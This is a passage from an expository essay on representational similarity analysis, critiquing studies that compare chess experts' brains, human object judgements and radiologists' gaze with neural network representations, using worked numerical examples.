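The standard way to estimate this is a bootstrap, which resamples the existing people and items. But resampling both at once counts the noise three times, so a real difference between two models can look like chance. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining the results with those from bootstraps that resample only people or only items.

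### Forty boards in a brain scanner

*Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts* (Costantino, Bilalić and Op de Beeck, 2025) used RSA to compare 20 experts with 20 novices. The experts had official or online ratings of at least 1800. The novices knew the rules and could recognise a checkmate, but had no rating or formal training. Both groups looked at chess boards in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

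The researchers built the 40 boards in pairs, like those in the example. One board in each pair contained a checkmate, and the other was a near-copy in which one pawn disrupted the mate. They also sorted the boards into five types of strategy, according to the pieces involved and the complexity of the mate. For example, one type used a knight and bishop, and another used a queen and rook.

This gave three predicted matrices, in which a pair scores 0 if the boards share a label and 1 if they don't. The 40 boards form 780 pairs. Only 20 pairs count as visually alike, while 380 have the same checkmate status. No pair belongs to both groups, so the visual and checkmate matrices correlate at −0.16. A brain region that registered only that near-copies look alike would therefore not appear to register checkmate.

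According to *Science of Chess*, a blog on Lichess, each board appeared for 2.5 seconds, with a one-second gap before the next, and players pressed a button if they thought the current board was better for White than the previous one. Nobody asked them to look for checkmates, but the matrix the researchers built from the experts' preferences between boards closely resembled the predicted checkmate matrix. The novices' matrix had no clear order.

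The scans showed a similar contrast. In visual areas, both groups' brain matrices matched the visual prediction, with no significant difference between the groups. The experts' matrices matched the checkmate and strategy predictions more strongly than the novices' did. These differences appeared in parts of the parietal cortex, in intermediate visual areas, and in frontal areas involved in movement planning and working memory.

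*Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain* (Costantino, Platonov and colleagues, 2025) later summarises the work as showing a shift from surface visual features to relational information. The visual result doesn't quite fit that summary, because the correlations show that experts encode more about strategy and checkmate, but not that they encode less about how a board looks.

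Button presses during the task may also explain part of the checkmate result. An expert who spots every mate and guesses when two successive boards have the same status will press the button on about three-quarters of the checkmate boards and a quarter of the others. A novice who misses the mates will press it about equally often on both. Activity in brain areas that prepare the press would then differ between checkmate and other boards in experts only. Costantino and colleagues' analysis removed signals due to head movement, but it included no term for button presses. This omission matters most for the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Button presses are less likely to explain the differences in visual areas. Asking players to press for the worse board in half of the rounds would separate the effect of checkmate status from that of button presses.

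Costantino and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the strategy labels. The labels depend partly on which pieces are involved, so the strategy matrix has a visual component. If experts tell the pieces apart more readily than novices do, some of their stronger match to this matrix could come from distinguishing bishops from rooks.

### What fewer dimensions mean

Costantino and colleagues also found that most brain regions responded to the boards in fewer dimensions in experts than in novices. Their measure was the participation ratio. To calculate it, a researcher finds the independent directions in which the responses vary from board to board and the variance *λ* along each one. Then

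participation ratio = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one direction. With 40 boards there can be at most 39 directions, because the calculation first subtracts the average response.

Costantino and colleagues link the lower ratio in experts to chunking and template theory, which they take to predict more compact representations. But a chunk is a group of pieces on one board, whereas the participation ratio describes how responses differ across a whole set of boards. It doesn't count chunks or measure their size, and it can fall when nothing has been compressed. Here are three invented sets of responses:

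| Responses | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Ten directions, each with variance 1 | 10² / 10 = 10 |
| The same ten, plus a checkmate direction with variance 5 | 15² / 35 = 6.4 |
| The original ten, plus noise with variance 0.5 in all 39 directions | 29.5² / 29.75 = 29.3 |

The second set contains everything in the first plus one more distinction, but its ratio is lower because the new direction dominates. The RSA results suggest that something similar could have happened in experts, whose responses separated mates from non-mates more strongly. The experts' lower ratio may therefore be another result of this stronger separation, and not independent evidence of efficient coding.

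The third set shows the effect of noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this bias in transformers, where the variation that acted as noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. If novices' responses to the same board varied more between viewings than experts' did, perhaps because novices were guessing, that alone would raise their ratio. Each person also had between five and ten scanning runs, and fewer runs leave more noise in the average.

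A small number of boards biases the ratio downwards. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for data without noise:

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / items + 1 / channels + 1 / true ratio

With 40 boards and 1,000 voxels, a true ratio of 20 would be measured as about 13, and a true ratio of 100 as about 28. Both groups saw the same boards, so this bias wouldn't create a difference between them, but it would make a real difference look smaller.

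Chun and colleagues also give a correction for noise that needs only two recordings of each item. It multiplies responses from one recording by responses from the other, so noise that is unrelated between them averages out. Costantino and colleagues could apply it because every participant completed at least five runs. If experts still had a lower ratio after this correction, noise would be a much less likely explanation. Testing for chunking would require more, such as measuring the size of each player's chunks in a recall task and checking whether players with larger chunks have lower ratios.

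### Do networks and players process boards in the same order?

The same research group had already compared chess players with networks in *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players* (Costantino, Gunay and colleagues, 2024). They joined two networks. The first turned a picture of a chess board into a list of pieces and squares. The second was a publicly available version of AlphaZero that had learned from labelled examples instead of self-play.

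The researchers showed the combined network 5,000 boards and computed a dissimilarity matrix for each layer. They then used regression to predict each layer's matrix from three others, which compared the boards by pixels, number of pieces and Stockfish score. Early layers mostly reflected visual details, and later ones increasingly reflected the Stockfish scores.

The researchers scanned 20 experts and 13 novices as they looked at the 40 paired boards, then trained linear classifiers to predict each board's visual identity, strategy and checkmate status from activity in each brain region. Regions at the back of the brain mostly carried visual information, while in experts, regions further forward carried strategic information. The researchers concluded that people and networks process chess similarly. In a 2025 conference abstract, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues call the similarity "striking".

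A shared progression from appearance to strategy is weak evidence of similarity, because the network's design almost guarantees it. The first part of the network turns pixels into a list of pieces and the last part evaluates the position, so information about pixels will be easiest to find near the start and information about value near the end, whatever happens in between. A network that evaluated positions completely differently from humans would show the same progression.

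The two halves of the comparison also used different boards, properties and methods. A direct test would show the network the same 40 boards and correlate each layer's matrix with each expert's brain matrix. The results should be compared with at least the experts' noise ceiling, the same network's match with novices, and the match for simple models such as piece counts. Nili and colleagues warn that explaining some of the variance in a brain region is "a very low bar", because many quite different models can do it.

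A layer may also contain the distinctions that experts make but in the wrong proportions. In the four-position example, unit 2 rises when the pawn prevents mate, but unit 1 dominates the distances. Schütt and colleagues' method lets a researcher reweight the network's features to fit the experts, but the researcher then has to test the weights on people and boards not used in the fitting, since a flexible model can fit almost any small matrix.

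The expert matrix can also come from players' judgments instead of brain scans. In the sorting experiment by Küchelmann and colleagues, each player spent 30 to 40 minutes making 210 decisions about whether two of 15 diagrams showed the same motif. The experts' decisions formed four groups: forks, skewers, pins and trapped pieces. (A skewer attacks two pieces in a line, usually with the more valuable one in front.) Intermediate players put pawn forks in a separate group. A researcher could show a network the same diagrams and test whether it groups them as experts or intermediates do. The sorting task measures which motifs players consciously group together, which may differ from what they notice in the first seconds of looking at a board.

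### Do they make the same mistakes?

Costantino and colleagues' 2024 study also compared the players' errors on the 40 boards, taken from their answers in an online practice task, with the errors of two networks. One was Leela, which had a nearly perfect score on the set of 5,000 boards, and the other was the weaker AlphaZero version, with 58% accuracy. The study defined the similarity between a group of players and a network as one minus the Euclidean distance between their error patterns. Experts were closer to Leela, and novices were closer to the weaker network.

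Differences in accuracy could produce this result even if no player and network tended to fail on the same boards. Suppose a player solves a share *p* of the boards and a network solves a share *q*. If their errors are unrelated, the share of boards where one is right and the other wrong is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

When every answer is either right or wrong, the Euclidean distance between two solvers is the square root of the number of boards that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The table uses invented scores for the players, treats Leela as flawless, and assumes that the weaker network also solves 58% of the 40 boards.

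| Player | Mismatches with flawless network | Mismatches with weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who solves 80% | 20% | 45% |
| Novice who solves 30% | 70% | 53% |
| Novice who solves 55% | 45% | 49% |

The first two rows reproduce the reported pattern without any shared errors. The third doesn't, because a player who solves more than half of the boards will be closer to the flawless network unless errors overlap. So accuracy alone can explain the result if the novices solved fewer than half of the boards. If they solved more, their closeness to the weaker network would suggest that some of the same boards were hard for both.

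A better measure would subtract the agreement expected from accuracy. If *A* is the share of boards on which a player and a network are both right or both wrong, and *E* is the share expected from their accuracies, then

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

For the novice who solves 30%, *E* with the weaker network is 47%. Agreement on 60% of boards would give a *κ* of 0.25, which would be some evidence of shared errors. Against a flawless network, *A* always equals *E*, so *κ* is 0 for every player. Such a network has no mistakes to compare with a player's, so a comparison with Leela would need harder boards.

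Costantino and colleagues suggest that long training without human labels may be essential for a network to behave like an expert. Leela learned by playing, but it is also much stronger than the other network. To isolate the effect of the training method, they would need two networks that solve the same share of boards, one trained by self-play and the other on labelled examples. If experts still shared more errors with the self-play network, the training method would be a plausible reason.

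### Using paired boards to test one concept

The paired boards can also be used without a scanner to test a label for a single feature in a network. Suppose a researcher has labelled a feature "White can force checkmate". For each of the 20 pairs, she subtracts the feature's activity on the near-copy from its activity on the checkmate board. If the label is right, nearly all the differences should be positive. If the feature follows the general layout instead, the differences should be small and as often negative as positive. In that case, 15 or more of the 20 would be positive by chance only about 2% of the time.

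A good score wouldn't rule out other labels. The feature might respond to the pawn's position, which always changes along with the checkmate. The researcher can check this by adding a third version of each board, with the same pawn on a different square but the mate still working. She can also compare mates of different types. The table shows how much the feature's activity should change between a checkmate board and three others.

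| What the feature follows | Near-copy without the mate | Pawn elsewhere, mate still works | Different type of mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General layout | Little | Little | A lot |
| Position of the pawn | A lot | A lot | Varies |
| One type of mate | A lot | Little | A lot |
| Any forced mate | A lot | Little | Little |
| White is winning easily | A lot, if the pawn also ends White's advantage | Little | Little |

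The last two rows can look the same, so the test also needs boards where White is winning easily but has no forced mate. The same problem affects the experts' brain data, because the players were judging which board was better for White.

Op de Beeck has used the opposite kind of pairing with bird experts. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, he described choosing birds that look very different but belong to the same species, such as a colourful male and a plainer female. In chess, the equivalent would be two boards with the same type of mate but few pieces on the same squares. Such pairs test whether a feature groups boards that look different. A correctly labelled feature should do this and also separate near-copies, which look alike.

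None of this yet uses the experts, because a written rule or a chess engine can confirm that a mate exists. The experts can help test whether the network's concept resembles theirs. Some near-copies probably fool players more than others. For each pair, the researcher could measure how far apart the two boards are in the experts' matrix and how much the feature's activity differs between them. If the feature works as experts' recognition does, its activity should differ most for the pairs that experts separate most clearly. With only 20 pairs, the correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so detecting a weaker resemblance would require more pairs.

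## Can representations match for the wrong reasons?

When a network's dissimilarity matrix correlates well with the experts', the network treats roughly the same pairs of items as alike, but it may do so because of a different property of those items. A network can also contain every distinction that experts make and still have a low correlation with them.

### Two properties that vary together

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) describes two imagined systems, one that responds only to how an object's surface reflects light and one that responds only to its shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both. With objects like these, the two systems' matrices will agree even though the systems respond to different properties. Dujmović and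 colleagues call this a mimic effect.

The same thing could easily happen in chess. Suppose an expert compares positions by how much danger the king is in, rated from 0 to 10, while a network layer encodes only the number of pieces on the board.

| Position | Danger to the king | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 |
| B | 7 | 24 |
| C | 2 | 12 |
| D | 1 | 8 |

The distance between two positions is the difference between their numbers. For the expert, C and D are closest (1), followed by A and B (2), and A and D are farthest apart (8). The piece counts put all six pairs in the same order, so *τ* is 1, although the layer contains no information about the king's safety.

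A better set of positions would include crowded boards with safe kings and nearly empty boards with kings under attack.

| Position | Danger to the king | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded, king attacked | 9 | 30 |
| Crowded, king safe | 2 | 28 |
| Few pieces, king attacked | 8 | 10 |
| Few pieces, king safe | 0 | 7 |

Now the expert's closest pair is the two positions with attacked kings, while the network's is the two crowded boards. The expert and the network order seven pairs of distances the same way and eight the opposite way, so *τ* falls to −0.07.

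Adding more positions like the first four would not have exposed the problem. Nor would a permutation test, which checks whether a match is due to chance. This match isn't, because danger and piece count are correlated in those positions. A noise ceiling wouldn't help, since a match based on piece count would reach it.

Dujmović and colleagues produced the effect in real networks. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships. For some copies of the network, they added one pixel to each photograph whose position indicated the category. These copies learned to use only the pixel, so they classified perfectly when it was there and did little better than guessing when it wasn't.

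In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the normal network's distances between categories. If the normal network treated dogs and cats as similar, the dog pixel and the cat pixel were close together. The pixel-reading network then matched the normal one about as well as two normal networks match each other. With other placements, the match was much weaker. A network trained with a similar trick, using a small patch, matched recordings from macaques' inferotemporal cortex (a brain region that helps to recognise objects) as well as a normally trained network did.

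Ordinary pictures don't contain pixels placed to fit a brain recording, so a final experiment placed them according to the ordinary hierarchy of categories, without using brain data. The researchers put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for objects, and kept those for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human inferotemporal cortex as well as a normal network did. Colour, texture or any other property that follows the same hierarchy could have the same effect. This makes confounds plausible in ordinary sets of pictures, though Dujmović and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't show they caused any published match.

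They don't object to comparing brain data with a matrix built from a stated hypothesis, as Costantino and colleagues did for checkmate. They worry about comparing two complex systems on rich images, where nobody can list all the properties that might vary together. They recommend using several sets of items and changing the suspected properties one at a time.

### Everyday objects

The largest comparisons between people and networks use photographs of everyday objects and the judgements of ordinary people. Usually, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which implies that the other two are more alike. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects. They got comparable choices from the network VGG-16 by calculating, for each of 20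 million sets of three pictures, which two had the most similar activations in its second-to-last layer.

They then looked for a small number of dimensions that would predict the choices. The fitting method gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension and pushes most scores to zero, so that a few properties describe each object. It found 68 dimensions from people's choices and 70 from the network's.

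Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly semantic, such as "food". They agreed on 82% of them, and a third rater settled the rest. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Other networks showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text.

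Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a correlation of 0.55 between people's representations and those of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. A few pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even close matches had odd exceptions. People's animal dimension covered animals consistently, while the network's counterpart gave some animals very low scores and gave high scores to cages and mesh. People and the network also often made the same choice using different dimensions.

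Standard interpretability methods had not exposed these differences. Saliency maps highlighted sensible parts of the pictures, and artificial pictures generated to maximise a dimension matched its label. A researcher who used only these methods would probably have accepted "animal" as correct.

VGG-16 may rely more on visual properties than people do partly because their tasks differed. VGG-16 learned to classify photographs, for which visual properties may be enough, whereas people judging similarity may think about what objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might also rely mainly on visual properties when simply recognising an object.

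Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to make networks more like people by training them in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear transformation of a large network's activations to people's odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of choices in test data, where disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%.
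2. The teacher sorted a large collection of photographs into clusters and made its own choices for new sets of three.
3. Other networks learned to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

The researchers tested these networks on new judgements from 473 people. The table gives the range across networks, and guessing would score 33%.

| Pictures to compare | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
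|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The biggest gains were on very different categories. Before training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, it placed lizards near other animals.

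Some networks score higher than the agreement among people, but this doesn't make them more humanlike than people. A network can predict the majority's choice better than the typical person does. Suppose four out of five people choose the same picture. A network that also chooses it scores 100%. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement among people by comparing each person with the majority of the others. Four people match and one doesn't, so the agreement is 80%.

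Once a network has been trained on similarity judgements, matching further judgements is weaker evidence that it forms human-like concepts by itself. Response times provide a more independent check. After training, the networks tended to be less certain about the choices that took people longer. For very different categories, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.51, compared with −0.01 to 0.18 before training. The networks weren't trained on response times, but the check is not fully independent because the teacher model had learned from estimates of people's uncertainty.

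These networks also don't account for context, although how similar two things seem to people can depend on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that accounting for context makes the match with human judgments closer.

The teacher's success suggests another reason to be cautious about low scores. A linear transformation was enough, so the large network must already have contained much of the information needed to predict people's choices.

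### When packing hides a shared concept

Because of superposition, two networks can pack the same features into their units in different ways. Here are two invented networks that each pack three tactics into two units:

| Tactic in the position | Network A (units 1 and 2) | Network B (units 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Pin | 3, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Skewer | 5, 0 | 3, 4 |

If each position contains only one tactic, you can identify that tactic from either network's activations. But forks are closest to pins in network A (a distance of 3.2) and furthest from them in network B (7.1). The two networks order one pair of distances the same way and two the opposite way, so *τ* is −0.33.

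Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how much packing lowers an RSA score. Suppose two networks represent the same *n* features, which vary independently, and each network packs them at random into *m* units. Then

expected RSA score ≈ *m* / (*m* + *n*)

With 1,000 features in 250 units, the expected score is only 0.20. But by the rule Liu and colleagues use, about 46 units should be enough to recover all the features if no more than ten are active at once. The low score would therefore not mean that either network had lost information.

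If the networks share only some of their features, the score falls roughly in proportion. Two networks that share half of their 1,000 features but have 900 units each would score 0.5 × 900/1,900, or 0.24. That is higher than the score for the first pair, even though the first pair's features are identical. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. The formula probably exaggerates the effect in practice, because networks trained on similar tasks may pack their features in similar ways.

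Packing several features into one unit also affects comparisons between single units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that a unit responding equally to *n* unrelated features has a correlation of only 1/√*n* with a unit that responds to one of them. For three features, the correlation is 0.58.

They used sparse autoencoders to try to undo the packing. In pairs of small networks trained on 64 artificial features, comparing autoencoder features instead of units raised the match sharply when each network had 16 or 32 units. With eight units the match fell, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features.

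Replacing a network's activations with its autoencoder features also improved predictions of brain activity in people looking at photographs, by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for another. But in a middle layer of one network, the autoencoder features matched less well than the units had. Longon and colleagues accept that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering the network's own.

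Liu and colleagues compared pairs of vision networks and found that one network's autoencoder features usually predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, to rebuild each network's activations from the other's features as well as its own. That training favours this result, so separately trained autoencoders would be a stronger test.

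A researcher comparing a chess network with experts could compute one matrix from its raw activations and another from its transcoder features. If only the second matched the experts, packing might be why the first didn't. The researcher should also try an untrained autoencoder of the same size, as Longon and colleagues did, to check that the better match doesn't come just from having more numbers to compare. Researchers can unpack only the network's side for now, because training an autoencoder on brain activity requires far more data than a typical scanning study collects.

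### When the measure hides it

Simple properties can dominate the measured distance between representations even if they matter less to what a network does. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks learned to compute properties of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed a hard property (whether a sum was odd or even) looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple properties. The comparison used Euclidean distance, which gives most weight to whatever changes the activations most.

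How well a model matches people also depends on the layer. The 2026 paper *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks, which apply the same calculation all over an image, matched people best in their last layer, while transformers trained on pictures with text matched best in their middle layers. A researcher who looked only at the last layer could miss a good match, but trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the score. The researcher can avoid both problems by using one set of items to choose the layer and another to test it.

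Some researchers repeat their analysis with other measures. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, another 2026 study, did this for people viewing scenes and got consistent results. Such agreement makes it less likely that the result came from the choice of measure, but it can't remove a confound in the pictures.

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) argues that different measures identify different mechanisms as shared, and that RSA provides no way to decide which of them matters for recognising objects. A causal intervention could help decide this for the network. If removing the distinctions that one measure emphasises leaves the network's choices unchanged, a match on those distinctions is weak evidence about how it chooses.

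### Does good prediction show a shared mechanism?

Many researchers call neural networks the best models of human vision, largely because they predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that good predictions don't show that the networks work the way human vision does. They distinguish studies that measure how well a model predicts overall across varied images from controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one property to test a hypothesis.

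One example from Bowers and colleagues is Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. It includes data from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to test how much networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averages the results for the two kinds of picture, so a network's rating doesn't show how much it relies on shape. Bowers and colleagues add that when researchers run controlled experiments, networks reproduce almost none of the findings from human psychology.

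The journal published 29 commentaries alongside the article. One group, including Brain-Score developer Schrimpf, complained that the critics had offered no alternative models and had avoided public benchmarks. This is a reasonable objection when choosing which model to work on next, but it doesn't answer the point about mechanism, because the best available predictor may still work quite differently from a person.

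Others accepted much of the criticism but disagreed about the remedy. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) argued that as networks grow larger and more accurate, their strategies are becoming less human, and called for better training data and algorithms. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) wanted tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions.

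Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that researchers can use networks to express many hypotheses about the mind, so one network's failure doesn't count against all of them. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise defended networks as a general framework for psychology.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted researchers to abandon neural networks. They still argued that models should aim to explain findings, not just predict data. By then the two sides agreed that networks would be useful, and differed mainly over what counts as evidence that a network works the way people do.

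Bowers and colleagues have the better case on that question, at least for claims about particular concepts. A high prediction score can help a researcher choose which network or layer to study. But to test a claim such as "this feature tracks king safety", the researcher can vary king safety while holding material, piece count and layout as steady as possible. If the feature doesn't respond as expected, the label is wrong, even if the whole layer predicts experts' judgements well.

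### Whose judgements should count?

Everyday objects have the advantage that almost everyone is an expert on them. In chess, the answer may depend on whom the researcher asks, as the sorting experiment by Küchelmann and colleagues suggests. A network that has an expert's concept should match experts better than it matches novices on the same positions. If it matches both equally well, it may be responding to something anyone can see, such as where the pieces are.

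Averaging the experts' judgments can be misleading when they disagree. Suppose four positions cover every combination of a fork or a pin with an open or a blocked centre. Half the experts group them by tactic and half by centre. Two positions have a distance of 0 if an expert groups them together and 1 if not. The table compares two networks with these experts, using ordinary correlations.

| Network | Match with tactic experts | Match with centre experts | Average |
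|---|---|---|---|
| Groups exactly by tactic | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reproduces the average of all the experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The upper bound of the noise ceiling is also 0.5, so the second network looks as good as any network could be. But it doesn't group the positions the way any single expert does, while the first network groups them exactly as half the experts do. Reporting the match with each expert separately would show this. If the experts fall into clear groups, the researcher can use each group as a separate standard, but should identify the groups before looking at the network to avoid picking the experts who happen to agree with it.

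Matching people perfectly isn't always desirable either. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people's judgements may vary across individuals and cultures, and that they contain mistakes and contradictions. A chess engine can settle whether a position has a forced mate, so a feature labelled "forced mate" can have the right label even if it doesn't match experts' mistaken judgements. King safety has no such definitive answer, so when strong players disagree about a position, a feature that matches only some of their judgements isn't necessarily wrong.

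## Do medical models attend to what clinicians look at?

Comparing a network's saliency maps with where clinicians look can serve as an external check on the network. If a network that reports a pneumothorax depends on the edge of the collapsed lung, where radiologists also look, it is more likely to be detecting the condition itself than something that often accompanies it, such as the tube doctors insert to treat it. The value of such a match depends on what gaze reveals about experts and on how researchers measure the match.

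### How clinicians look at images

Radiologists take in a lot from an image before their eyes move. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews decades of research on this, much of it by Kundel and Nodine. When radiologists saw chest X-rays for only 200 milliseconds, they classified about 70% of them correctly, and with unlimited time they were almost perfect.

Radiologists can form this first impression without knowing where the abnormality is. Evans and colleagues showed them mammograms for a quarter of a second to two seconds. The radiologists could tell normal from abnormal ones better than chance, but they did no better than chance at marking the most suspicious spot on an outline of the breast. They also beat chance when the women had cancer in one breast and the radiologists saw only the other, which had no visible signs of cancer. They seem to respond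 to something in the tissue's overall texture.

Experts look at less of a medical image than beginners do, and their eyes often go to an abnormality almost at once. Strong chess players similarly need fewer fixations. In one study of lung CT scans, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules (small round spots that may be cancer).

When radiologists miss a nodule, their eyes have often been on it. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians who were searching chest X-rays and sorted the missed nodules into three groups. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their cut-offs. (At a distance of 60 cm, 2.8 degrees is about 3 cm on the screen.)

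| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition | Rested there for less than 600 milliseconds | 25% |
| Decision | Rested there for longer, but the clinician did not report it | 45% |

The border between the last two groups is debatable. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off may misclassify errors. The proportions also vary with the type of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively rare in lung CT, and search errors were almost absent when radiologists viewed a virtual flight through the colon. Still, observers often look for a long time at lesions they miss. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that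 affect observer performance* cites a study of chest X-rays in which observers had looked at 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second.

### What gaze leaves out

As with chess players, a fixation doesn't show what an expert took in. Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a lung CT scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it. Their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. A gaze map from these readings would mark the gorilla as a place the radiologists examined, although it played no part in what they reported.

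Experts can also use what they don't look at directly. When observers saw an X-ray for 300 milliseconds, they still detected nodules 5 degrees from where they were looking, though their detection rate halved. In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded pathologists searching lymph node slides for cancer, and one pathologist reached a diagnosis without looking at every tumour area. When eight pathologists returned after 12 months, the same person could look at the same slide quite differently.

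A map of a radiologist's gaze over a whole reading can peak away from a finding, even when the radiologist looked at the finding and reported it. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, studied 987 findings that radiologists had reported and outlined. In 99.5% of cases, the radiologist had looked inside the outline at least once. But a typical reading had 114 fixations, and the map of the whole reading peaked inside the outline only 40.6% of the time. A map of where that type of finding usually appears, made without gaze data, did better (50.4%).

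Gaze became much more informative when the researchers also used the timing of the dictated report. Combining the fixations made around the time of each mention with the finding's usual location and words such as "left" raised the figure to 79%, and a small trained model reached 82.5%. The trained model's score fell by 28 percentage points when they replaced the recordings with those of other patients who had the same finding in the same general area. Gaze therefore contains information about particular findings, although a raw gaze map mostly shows how the clinician searched the image.

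### How researchers make and compare the maps

To make a gaze map, researchers usually place a blurred spot at each fixation, make it stronger if the fixation lasted longer, and add up the spots. The blur allows for uncertainty about exactly where the person was looking.

There are many ways to make a saliency map. Grad-CAM, one of the most common in medicine, uses a network's last layer that still has a spatial layout. Each channel *k* of that layer is a coarse grid of activations, *A*ₖ. For a given diagnosis,

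map = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …)

where *α*ₖ is how much the score for the diagnosis would change, on average, with a small increase in channel *k*. The occlusion method instead covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the probability of the diagnosis falls. For transformers, attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate which patches the information came from.

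A common way to compare two maps is to turn each into a yes-or-no mask and compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Another is to correlate the maps' values across all pixels. Either score can be high because of centre bias, people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture. All chest X-rays have the lungs and heart in roughly the same place, so a map that highlights that area can score well against anyone's gaze on any patient.

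In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 chest X-rays that the same five radiologists had read while dictating reports. Each radiologist's gaze map correlated at 0.632 with the average map of the other four. A simple outline of the lung area, which contained no information about disease, correlated about as well, at 0.637.

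They corrected for this with shuffled measures, which give credit only for matching what was special about the gaze on one X-ray:

shuffled correlation = correlation with gaze on this X-ray − correlation with average gaze on all X-rays

They applied Grad-CAM to two networks trained to detect 14 labels, such as particular diseases or "no finding". One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other also had attention gates, which learn to emphasise some parts of an image. The middle column of the table is the first column minus the last.

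| Map | Correlation with gaze on this X-ray | Correlation with average gaze | Shuffled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung area | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, attention gates | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 |

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after the correction, saliency maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. The last column supports this, but the result is weak. The best network's map resembled the gaze on the X-ray far less than another radiologist's gaze did, and it tied only because it also resembled the average gaze less. A map of random noise would score 0, barely below the tied scores. On a second shuffled measure, where chance is 0.5, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the same network scored 0.529.

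The radiologists' own low agreement scores show that they mostly share a general path of gaze around the chest. Agreement was higher on the 74 abnormal X-rays (0.048) than on the 17 normal ones (−0.056), probably because a normal X-ray has no obvious place to look at for longer. Such a low baseline makes it hard to tell a good saliency map from a poor one.

The best-scoring map also averaged the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels, including diseases the patient did not have. Averaging makes sense if the aim is to imitate a radiologist, who has to check for everything. But a researcher testing whether a network recognises pneumothorax needs the map for pneumothorax alone.

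### Faces and genetic conditions

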